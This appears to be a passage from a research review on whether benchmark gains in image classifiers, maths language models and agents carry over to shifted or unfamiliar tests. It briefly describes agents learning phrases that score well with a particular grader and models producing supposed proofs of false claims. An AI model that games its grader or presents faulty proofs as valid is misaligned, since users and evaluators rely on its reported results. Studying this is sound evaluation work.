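Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the test to more than 3,000 trained models and to pictures collected for practical work. Three of their datasets come from WILDS, a collection of benchmarks for shifts that occur in real applications. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy on the shifted data that the line explains, with accuracy measured on the probit scale.

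| WILDS dataset | Task | What changes in the shifted test | Fit of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | Classify satellite images | Later years (2016–18 instead of 2002–13), scored on the worst region | R² of 0.98 |
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a camera-trap photograph | Cameras in places the model has never seen | R² of 0.88 for models pretrained on ImageNet, 0.54 for the rest |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumour in a patch of tissue | A hospital the model has never seen | No precise line |

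A team that improves its satellite-image classifier on old images can predict fairly precisely how much better it will do on newer ones. Miller and colleagues separately changed the amount of training data, the length of training and the technical settings, and each change moved the models along the same line relating performance on old and new images. This partly addresses the concern that correlations across models are weak evidence about any single improvement. It does not cover changes aimed at the benchmark itself, such as training on its answers.

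For camera traps, the line relating accuracy on familiar cameras to accuracy on new ones differs between pretrained models, which were first trained on another dataset (here ImageNet), and models trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues suspect that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints prepares a model for cameras at new angles. That would help less with satellite images, which are always taken from overhead, and pretrained satellite models did stay on the same line as the others. A team that switches to a pretrained model can therefore end up on a new line, which it can't predict from the results of its earlier models.

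On the tissue images, models with about 95% accuracy at the hospitals that supplied their training images ranged from 50% to 95% at the new hospital. Guessing would give 50%, since there are only two possible answers. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and some models evidently relied on how the training hospitals' images looked.

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google popularised the term "underspecification" for this problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test set but behave differently elsewhere. Two runs may differ only in the random numbers they start from, and the developer cannot tell from the benchmark which model is better. Suppose a company that supplies a classifier to hospitals raises its accuracy from 94% to 95% at the familiar hospitals. With a spread like the one above, accuracy at a new hospital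 could rise or fall by twenty points for reasons unrelated to the upgrade. A transfer ratio calculated from one run of each version would then be close to meaningless.

Repeating the training does not fully remove the spread among types of model, which persisted when Miller and colleagues averaged ten runs of each. Training on randomly altered copies of the images reduced the spread but did not eliminate it. The test set may be part of the cause. Patches from one slide look alike, so they may provide less information than the same number of unrelated images, as with the reading-test questions that shared a passage. In a simulation with CIFAR-10 pictures, near-duplicates in the test set increased the spread much more than near-duplicates in the training set did.

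The size of a visible change is a poor guide to whether models' accuracy on the original and altered images will still follow a line. Adding fog to CIFAR-10 pictures left the relationship almost perfectly linear, but adding random noise to each pixel lowered R² to 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the pictures, R² rose to 0.93. Their mathematical model predicts this, but it describes much simpler data than photographs of animals or tissue.

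### Better on the benchmark and no better elsewhere

A practitioner with a wildlife or satellite project usually adapts a model that did well on ImageNet. Miller and colleagues cite earlier work by Simon Kornblith and others in which better ImageNet models also did better on other image tasks after such retraining. However, in the later paper *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six datasets collected to solve practical problems. On several of them, the models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently do better.

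This failure is harder to dismiss than the drop on rebuilt ImageNet, because here the gains did not carry over. It also limits what we can conclude from ImageNot, where model designs kept their ranking on a very different dataset, because ImageNot was still a large dataset built for comparing models. On some of the six practical tasks, randomly altering the training images improved results even when a newer model design did not, so improvement was possible but progress on ImageNet had not produced it.

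Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases in real data where models that scored higher on familiar images scored lower on shifted ones. They point out that researchers usually keep only the versions of a model with the best scores on familiar images, then test those on shifted data. This discards the versions that would have revealed the inverse pattern and those that would have worked best on the shifted data.

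Teney and colleagues also describe a large study by Florian Wenzel and others, who adapted ImageNet models to many datasets. On only some datasets did the points form a rising line, with scores on shifted images increasing along with scores on familiar ones. On others the points formed a horizontal band, so models that scored higher on familiar images did no better on shifted ones. Some datasets produced a vertical band, where models with equal scores on familiar images had very different scores on shifted ones, and some showed no clear pattern.

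Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify one way that accuracy on familiar images can be inversely related to accuracy on new ones. A model that fits wrongly labelled training images has to rely on details unrelated to the category, such as a mark in one corner. This may lower accuracy only slightly on familiar images, where such details hardly vary, but a lot on images where they do. Sanyal and colleagues show that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative, and for a simple linear classifier they prove how large the error must be for given amounts of each. These conditions are plausible because wrong labels are common in large datasets, but the proof can't establish how often real shifts meet them.

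### Do the benchmarks contain the harmful shifts?

Some researchers took the straight lines as a sign that shortcuts are a minor problem. If many models relied on clues that work only in the training data, better scores there would often come with worse results elsewhere, and mostly they don't. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) reply in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the benchmarks don't test whether shortcuts are a problem.

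Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives an example from chest X-rays. In one dataset, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will score well on that dataset and at any second hospital whose X-rays show the same pattern, so a plot comparing the two scores will be misleadingly reassuring. But the model will miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. To expose the shortcut, a test has to include data that breaks the link between tube and illness.

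Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on such clues, and show that the line disappears under those conditions. They find the line in most of the leading datasets they checked. They recommend that researchers favour benchmarks without the line and look for events that change the usual associations, such as a pandemic.

This argument is sound for tests of shortcuts but weaker for transfer in general. A benchmark chosen because the line fails there can show that gains sometimes fail to transfer, but not how often. If the owner of a satellite classifier expects next year's images to differ from this year's as they have in past years, she can use the line to estimate whether a gain will carry over. A hospital has more reason to worry, because it may use the classifier on patients at an earlier stage of illness than those in the training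 data.

A line for a whole test set can also hide a group of images on which the stronger model does worse. Suppose two models read 100 X-rays from a new hospital. On 75 of them, the stronger model gets 57 right and the weaker one 60. On the other 25, the stronger model gets 20 right and the weaker one 10. The stronger model gets more right overall, 77 to 70, even though it does worse on the group of 75.

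Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for groups of images on which models did worse the better they scored on images like their training data. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and used a program to find the group of images unlike the training data with the strongest negative correlation between the two scores. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on 55,000 of the 71,433 images. The largest group with a clearly negative correlation made up about 40% of the tissue images from one hospital, 25% of the camera-trap photographs from one location and only 6% of a set of sketches.

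A search for unfavourable results will usually find some, so the team measured the final correlations on models that had played no part in the search. The pattern held even when those models came from entirely different families. Randomly chosen images kept the positive correlation, while the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the groups found by the search are not just collections of hard or mislabelled pictures.

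The checks establish that the reversals are real for those images, but they give a hospital little to act on. In the X-ray group, 68% of images carried one label for unusual findings in the lining of the lung, compared with 61% in the full set, and a difference that small would not let a doctor recognise the affected patients. The team also tried having AI models describe the groups in words, but the results were unreliable. The claim about the line is also slightly weaker in the conference version by Salaudeen and colleagues, which says that the line can be an artifact of combining different images, while the preprint says it is "often an artifact".

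The pattern may also be different for newer systems. Salaudeen and colleagues tested models trained on both images and text, but not on the task itself. On the same selected groups, the models' scores on familiar and shifted images correlated positively, at 0.62 or higher on the five datasets listed. This is only weakly reassuring, because the "familiar" images are no more familiar to such a model than the shifted ones. It was not trained for the task on either set, and it may have seen both in its training data, since the datasets are public.

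### Training methods designed for shift

Researchers in domain generalisation look for training methods that avoid clues that ordinary training may pick up but that fail elsewhere. They train a model on data from several sources, called domains, and test it on a source it has never seen. PACS, a standard dataset, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Researchers might train a model on the first three and test it on the sketches. Many of the methods reward a model for relying on features that behave the same way in every training domain, in the hope that those features will also hold in a new domain.

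Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) found in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that earlier papers had compared methods for generalising to new domains under inconsistent conditions. They built DomainBed, a common testbed with seven datasets and nine baseline algorithms. When they carefully implemented ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the training data, it matched the best published results on every dataset.

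Much of the difficulty comes from tuning. Every method has settings, and a developer who chooses them by looking at the test domain uses information that nobody would have in practice. This is another form of reusing a test set, and it can make a new method look better than an old one merely because its inventors spent more effort tuning it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and they compared three such rules.

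The result has held up in later studies on DomainBed and WILDS. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, summarising these studies in 2025, report that no special method consistently beats ordinary training on the two benchmarks. It is less clear whether the methods do not work or the benchmarks give them nothing to fix. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a benchmark with deliberately planted shortcuts, supports the second explanation. It notes that the datasets in DomainBed, apart from one simple set of coloured digits, create no explicit link between surroundings and category, and that the WILDS satellite images do not reverse the links a model sees in training.

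*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes experiments that planted a false clue in medical data and then reversed it in the test data. When the clue was extremely strong, models trained the ordinary way relied on it completely and did worse than chance. The domain generalization methods did better, but still far worse than a model trained on data without the clue. With weaker clues, their advantage was not significant. The standard benchmarks therefore probably fail to show some benefit from these methods, though a modest one that appears in conditions more extreme than most developers expect to meet.

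*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out another weakness in the comparison. The usual definition of the task requires an unseen test domain but doesn't specify whether a model may start from pretrained weights. A model pretrained on ImageNet has already been trained on more than a million photographs, so the "photographs" domain of PACS is hardly new to it. Today's general-purpose models are trained on so much of the web that the same doubt applies to almost any public image.

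### Estimating accuracy without labels

All these tests need correct labels for the new images, and at a new hospital those may take experts months to produce. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to estimate accuracy without them, using how often pairs of models give the same answer. The paper reports that when models' accuracy on the new images is linearly related to their accuracy on the original test images, the rates at which pairs of models agree on the two sets also follow a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

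To use this, a team counts how often each pair of models gives the same answer, first on the original test images and then on the unlabelled new ones. It plots the pairs on probit axes and fits a line. It then uses that line in place of the accuracy line to predict each model's new score from its original one. If the agreement line matched the line through AlexNet and PNASNet above, the team would predict that a model with 80% on the old test gets about 69% of the new photographs right. The difference between the predictions for an old and a new version of a model estimates the gain under the shift before anyone labels the new images.

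Agreement between models predicts accuracy best when the risk of failure is low. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ways to predict accuracy without labels, and one of its tests uses the separate categories of PACS. Agreement produced the best ranking of the five methods in five of the seven categories, with rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.92, where 1 is a perfect ranking. But the methods in the comparison failed on datasets where a shortcut was strongly tied to the category and the mix of groups changed. Agreement is especially prone to this failure because models can share a shortcut. Two X-ray models that both use chest tubes to identify collapsed lungs will agree about nearly every patient, including the untreated ones whose collapsed lungs they both miss.

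## Mathematics models on new questions and open problems

The rebuilt ImageNet test worked because the classifiers had never seen its photographs. Researchers can rarely be sure that a language model hasn't seen a test's questions, because its training data is vast and often secret. This problem also affects coding benchmarks. Mathematics is a good subject for studying it because answers are right or wrong, people write new questions every year, and some questions have no known answer.

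For several years the standard test was GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has about 8,500 school word problems, 1,319 of them for testing, and they need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In one, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. By mid-2024 the best models scored over 95%, but the questions had been online for three years, so the models may have seen them in training.

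### A thousand new school problems

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) followed the ImageNet study in building a new test set, GSM1k. The team's company, Scale AI, paid people to write the problems without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a given number of steps to solve, with step counts in the same proportions as in GSM8K. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended solution, and the team discarded any problem where their answer differed from the writer's. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed every check. Because models make more mistakes with large numbers, the team dropped another 170 so that the answers would be similar in size to those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

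To test how closely the new GSM1k problems matched the old ones, annotators tried to spot the one new problem among four old ones. They were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021 did about equally well on both sets. So if a newer model does clearly worse on GSM1k, it is unlikely to be because the questions are harder.

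| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% |
| Math-Shepherd | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% |

Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. Chance can move one model's difference by up to about four points, so a consistent pattern within a family is better evidence than most individual drops.

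Most of the progress on GSM8K still carried over to the new problems in GSM1k. Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral 7B with extra training in mathematics, had one of the largest drops in the study, but it beat Mistral 7B by 43.5 points on GSM8K and 39.0 on GSM1k, a transfer ratio of 0.90. Small leads were less reliable. Math-Shepherd beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by 6.6 points on GSM8K and by only 0.4 on GSM1k.

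The strongest models' scores barely dropped. Their developers may have been more careful to keep test questions out of the training data, or the models may have become good enough at arithmetic that having seen the questions made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and it would be odd for a company to protect only its largest model from contamination.

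To look for memorisation, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability that each model assigned to the exact wording of the GSM8K test set, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text from their training data. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to lose more accuracy on the new questions, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the correlation 0.6.) But the Llemma models assigned high probabilities to the test set and lost little accuracy, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K items in the training data. Math-Shepherd assigned fairly low probabilities and dropped by seven points. The researchers suggest that some developers overfitted without training on the test questions, by collecting training data that resembled the benchmark or by keeping whichever version of a model scored best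 on it.

### Giving every model the same practice

GSM1k can't reveal all of the effects of such practice. A model trained on thousands of problems in the style of GSM8K will probably also do better on GSM1k, which has the same style, even if it is no better at other kinds of mathematics. Researchers call this training on the test task. Unlike contamination, it doesn't require any test question to leak.

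Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, try to remove the advantage by preparing every model equally. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a benchmark that comes with training examples as well as test questions.
2. Train every model on the same examples. They made five passes through the data at each of three learning rates, which control how strongly each example changes the model, and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions.
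3. Score that version on the test questions and rank the models.
4. Repeat this for other benchmarks and see whether the rankings agree.

They applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, which required 1,464 retrained models, and also ranked the models as released. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks disagreed on average about roughly 12% of model pairs after retraining, down from 24%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between GSM8K and MathQA, the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

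Retraining might have made the models more alike, so the researchers also ranked the original models by how well they predicted text written in 2025, after all the models had come out. For base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after retraining (average tau of 0.78). Retraining therefore seems to have revealed differences that the models already had.

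Suppose a new model beats an old one by ten points as released, but by only two points once both have been trained on the same examples. Eight of the ten points then came from training that the old model could also have had. There is little reason to expect those eight points to carry over to other kinds of tasks, and they would be of little use to a company that plans to train the model on its own data. But a customer who uses the models as released, on tasks just like the benchmark's, would get the full ten-point gain.

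The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have, and some companies don't easily allow outsiders to retrain theirs. Most of the benchmarks were also multiple-choice, and a shared format can itself make rankings agree.

### Changing the numbers and adding a clause

Another approach is to alter existing questions slightly. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then generated 50 variants of each. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the variants than on the originals. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o went from 95% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing only the names, which made little difference.

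Adding an irrelevant clause to the questions produced the result that drew the most attention. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Clauses like this lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1%, and that of o1-preview, the best model on this test, from 92.7% to 77.4%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models imitate steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

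ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* soon questioned the statistics, treating each score on the 100 original questions as an uncertain estimate. For a model that gets 80% right, the uncertainty is about eight points either way. On this analysis, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. Two of those four results also look doubtful. The original table gives the base and chat versions of Gemma 7B identical average scores and spreads on the variants, and does the same for the two versions of Llama 3 8B, which suggests a copying error.

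Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models. Their analysis accounted for the tendency of variants of a hard question to all be hard, and they found a significant change in eight models. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals. In one GSM8K question, a child has 62 toys, but the question's template draws totals between 100 and 500. When the researchers accounted for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

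Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that someone who understands a question can solve it whatever names it uses, so they see any variation in a model's results as a weakness. They accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions. They also found that 98.3% of Gemma 2 9B's calculations on the variants were correct, compared with 98.9% on GSM8K. If a typical problem takes four calculations, that difference would lower the score by about two points, but the model's score fell by eight. Arithmetic errors therefore probably don't explain most of this model's drop, though they may for other models.

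The dispute is mainly about how much a model's score differs between the original and new questions. Among the better models, gains on the original questions carried over well to the new ones, as they did on the rebuilt ImageNet. GPT-4o led Gemma 2 9B by 8 points on the original questions and by almost 16 on the variants.

The ICLR Blogposts analysis found that irrelevant clauses caused a significant drop in accuracy for every model, so chance doesn't explain it. But a clause that its author considers irrelevant may seem relevant to a reasonable reader. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reran the test with GPT-4o and two newer Claude models. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the original clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. With all of them included, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them to be truly irrelevant,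 and on those accuracy fell by at most two points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

This weakens the original conclusion, but the filter may have removed fair questions. For example, it removed the clause "though last season the same bags used to contain 8 kgs each", which a careful pupil would ignore. The filter also used one language model to identify clauses that could fairly mislead another, and if the two share a weakness, it will discard the questions that expose that weakness. A better check would be to have people solve the same questions, as the GSM1k team did. Whether a clause is fairly misleading matters less to someone who relies on a model, because real requests contain many details that may or may not be relevant.

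### Contests held after a model's release

An altered question still needs much the same solution as the original. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) instead tested models on problems from mathematics competitions, whose organisers write new ones every year. They ran the tests within hours or days of each contest. A model released before a contest cannot have trained on its problems, unless the organisers reused old ones.

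They also used contests to measure contamination. They compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American contest with numerical answers, using human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 edition than expected from the human results, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The discrepancy was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest. Even the 2025 AIME was not completely new, since the team found similar versions of 8 of its 30 problems online.

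Progress still carried over to the new contests. On the 2025 HMMT, models from before September 2024 scored under 10%. Scores rose sharply with o1 and later models that work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% over four 2025 contests, but OpenAI released it after those contests, so contamination can't be ruled out for that score.

All four contests ask only for a final answer, which a model can sometimes reach by guessing a pattern or trying many cases. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested 11 leading models on writing full proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and found that their ability to write rigorous proofs was substantially limited. Balunovic and colleagues then tested six models on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5 did best with 16 of 42 points (38%), below the 19 needed for a bronze medal. It made 32 attempts at each proof and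 chose the winner in a knockout tournament. One judge looked at some of the raw attempts and estimated that scores would have been below 10% without this selection.

These findings quickly went out of date. In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini had reached the gold-medal standard at the same olympiad. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites the announcement, along with a paper titled "Gemini 2.5 pro capable of winning gold at imo 2025". Gemini 2.5 Pro had earned 13.3 points in MathArena's test, so if the title is accurate, the low score depended heavily on how the testers ran the model.

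*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes a larger version of MathArena, reports that by May 2026 GPT-5.5 had scored 98% on that year's USA olympiad and 74% on research-level questions drawn from new papers. Average performance across MathArena's benchmarks had risen from 45% to 84% in a year. Judging models' proofs by their AIME scores in spring 2025 would have been far too optimistic, but it would have been a worse mistake to assume that the proofs would stay weak.

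In May 2026, models still frequently produced supposed proofs when the MathArena team asked them to prove false research claims. A mathematician who doesn't know in advance whether a claim is true would have to check every such proof carefully.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Unlike a contest problem, an open problem has no known solution for a model to memorise, and no examiner has made sure that familiar techniques will be enough. By late 2026 AI had proved several famous conjectures. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result also implies two other central conjectures, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn round.

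Checking can also be stricter than on most benchmarks. OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture has been written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, so a fluent but faulty argument cannot fool the grader. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original conjecture, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. In May 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks* still found models unreliable at using Lean on difficult research problems, but in October the local smoothing proof was in Lean a day after the models found it.

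These proofs are strong evidence that progress in mathematics has carried over beyond the benchmarks, because memorised answers, practice with a test format and a lenient grader can't explain them. But we can't infer from them how likely a model is to solve the next problem. Suppose a laboratory tries 200 open problems, solves four and announces only those. The public sees four successes and no failures, although the success rate was 2%. The laboratory may also have picked problems that suit its models, such as those where a computer can easily test ideas.

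The success rate is harder to interpret because it depends partly on computing power. MathArena's olympiad test showed how much 32 attempts and a selection step can raise a model's score, and a laboratory working on a famous conjecture can run far more attempts. A mathematician who asks the same model once on an ordinary subscription may get a much weaker result.

A fairer test would fix a list of open problems in advance, give each model the same computing budget and publish every attempt. Researchers could then measure the gain between two versions of a model by running both on the same list. Some newer benchmarks already include open problems, which makes this easier. The test would still measure performance only where strict checking is possible, and the manager of the support department, for example, has no equivalent of Lean for checking whether her agent handled a complaint well.

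## Agents trained in simulated workplaces and tested in unfamiliar ones

Unlike a mathematics model, which only has to produce an answer, an agent has to look up an order, edit a spreadsheet or run a command, and then deal with the result. Developers can't let a half-trained agent practise on real customers, so they build simulated workplaces for it. The one in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) imitates the support department of an online shop for computer parts. It has more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and products, and 23 tools for searching and changing them.

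Agents learn in such places by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. In the imitation shop it works like this:

1. The agent attempts a task 16 times, each time in a fresh copy of the shop.
2. A language model checks each attempt against a list of requirements that experts wrote for the task. The reward is the share of requirements the attempt met.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average for the same task. It then adjusts the agent's model to make the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.
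4. The program moves on to other tasks and repeats the process.

The size of the adjustment usually depends on the attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight attempts fail, there is no difference in reward to learn from.

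Training on a reward reinforces any behavior that raises it. An agent trained in a simulated shop may learn to check the purchase date before promising a refund, which would help in any shop. It may also learn which phrases score well with its particular grader. We can't tell from a higher score in the same shop which of these it learned.

### How unfamiliar is the test?

Developers call many different tests "held out", and some of them share almost everything with the training.

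| What is new in the test | Example for a support agent | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The same refund request with another name, date and order number | Task template, tools, rules, grader |
| Tasks | New refund requests that someone wrote separately | Kind of task, tools, rules, grader |
| Kind of task | Warranty claims, after training only on refunds | Tools, records, usually the grader |
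| Tools | Another company's order system | The type of work |
| Domain | Repairing software | At most general habits, such as checking one's work |

The developer can also change the harness in any of these tests, so that the same model works through different software.

A new random seed can be enough to make an agent fail, and the classic demonstration comes from video games. Researchers used to train and test game-playing agents on the same levels. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun, a platform game that generates every level from a random number, so that they could train agents on some levels and test them on others. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. With fewer than 4,000, the agents did much better on the training levels than on new ones, and a gap remained even at 16,000. The team then built Procgen, a set of 16 games with levels generated the same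 way. In these games, the gap shrank as the number of training levels grew, but agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close it.

These tests changed only the layout and kept the rules, controls and goal the same. The agents started with no knowledge, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about shops, kitchens and software before it enters a simulation. It may therefore need far fewer examples, which would help because simulated workplaces usually offer hundreds of tasks instead of thousands of levels.

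### New tasks of a familiar kind

ALFWorld and ScienceWorld are text simulations of a household and a science laboratory. An agent reads a description of its surroundings and types commands such as "open fridge". The official tests use new tasks of the same kinds as the training tasks. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to imitate recorded solutions, without trial and error. It solved 94.1% of ALFWorld's official test, compared with 89.6% for the hand-written program that serves as the expert.

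The researchers then divided the tasks by difficulty, training only on the easier kinds and testing on harder kinds that the agent had never practised. For example, an agent might learn to clean objects and then have to heat one. The results for one model, Ministral 3-8B, show what was not visible in the official test.

| | Familiar kinds, before → after training | New kinds, before → after training | Transfer ratio |
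|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 8.2% → 98.6% | 0% → 34.4% | 0.38 |
| ScienceWorld | 14.4% → 38.8% | 5.1% → 15.6% | 0.43 |

After training, the agent solved 98.6% of tasks of familiar kinds but only 34.4% of tasks of new kinds, a low score that Ferraz and colleagues describe as a collapse. Part of the gap exists because the new kinds were harder to begin with. The agent had solved none of them before training, so its gain of 34.4 points was roughly two fifths of its gain on the familiar kinds. Other models did worse. In ALFWorld, Gemma 3-4B reached 61.6% on the familiar kinds and only 1.6% on the new ones, so it can have gained at most 1.6 points on the new ones.

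The team also trained agents to consult records of earlier attempts while they worked, which raised Ministral's success on ALFWorld's new kinds of task to 88.5%. But the records contained expert solutions to tasks of those same kinds, so the test was less unfamiliar. The result is still useful to an employer who can supply a few worked examples, because the method performed well with only five recorded attempts for each new kind of task.

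### From office work to software repair

Surge AI, the company that built the imitation shop, also ran a more demanding test. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B, an openly downloadable model, on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files, web pages and other office software. The model initially solved the tasks only rarely, so the team first trained it to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, and then used reinforcement learning on the same tasks. They tested the trained model on 40 similar tasks and five outside benchmarks.

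| Test | Before → after training | Gain | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 similar tasks | 10.0% → 27.5% | 17.5 points | |
| Toolathlon (long tasks across many applications) | 22.2% → 31.8% | 9.6 points | 0.55 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 20.5% → 26.3% | 5.8 points | 0.33 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% → 60.1% | 5.3 points | 0.30 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7% → 59.2% | 3.5 points | 0.20 |
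| Terminal-Bench 2 (work at a command line) | 44.9% → 47.7% | 2.8 points | 0.16 |

All five outside benchmark scores rose. The two software benchmarks are the most informative because the training included no software engineering. SWE-Bench Pro has flaws, but with 731 tasks, the margin of error on its gain is only about four points either way, so task sampling alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

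The ratios are much less certain than the gains because each one divides by the gain on 40 tasks, where the model went from solving four to solving eleven. The method for separately measured versions gives a 95% interval of about 1 to 34 points for that gain. Toolathlon's transfer ratio would be 0.28 if the true gain was 34 points, and greater than 1 if it was below 9.6.

Mehta and colleagues don't claim that their results are statistically significant. They ran the full training once, so they can't tell how much another run would differ, and they lacked the data to calculate proper intervals for every benchmark. The benchmarks are also correlated, so five rises are weaker evidence than five independent experiments would be. The τ²-Bench figures come from an earlier round of evaluation.

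Toolathlon was also partly familiar. The training tasks reused some of its tools, and the team had looked at Toolathlon scores when choosing the starting model and the stronger model for it to imitate. But the training included no Toolathlon tasks or graders, and the team did not use outside scores to decide when to stop training.

The reward also encouraged effort. An attempt that met fewer than half of the requirements could still earn up to 0.40 for using tools, using several different ones and finishing normally. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model giving up less often. This would matter most where the original model never succeeded, as on Toolathlon's office tasks, where success rose from 0% to 16.5% in an earlier evaluation. It is a less convincing explanation for finance tasks, where success rose from 25.0% to 35.1%. Giving up less often makes an agent more useful,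 but gains of this kind would soon reach a limit.

Training in the simulated shop produced higher transfer ratios. After one pass through 1,000 training tasks, GLM 4.6 improved from 25.4% to 36.8% on 150 randomly held-out tasks. It also gained 7.4 points on the retail part of τ²-Bench, 6.8 on Toolathlon and 4.5 on one part of BFCL, for transfer ratios of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.40. The retail benchmark is also a simulated shop, though with different tools, so a large part of the gain should carry over to it. Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that its environments teach general skills, and neither experiment compares them with cheaper environments.

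### When training makes an agent worse elsewhere

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found much less transfer. They trained small models by reinforcement learning in one of five simulations and tested them in all five. These results are for a model with seven billion parameters.

| Trained on | Gain there | Average gain on the other four | Transfer ratio |
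|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 65.4 points | 3.1 points | 0.05 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57.9 points | 4.8 points | 0.08 |
| TextCraft (making items in a game) | 47.3 points | 6.7 points | 0.14 |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | 14.9 points | 5.9 points | 0.40 |
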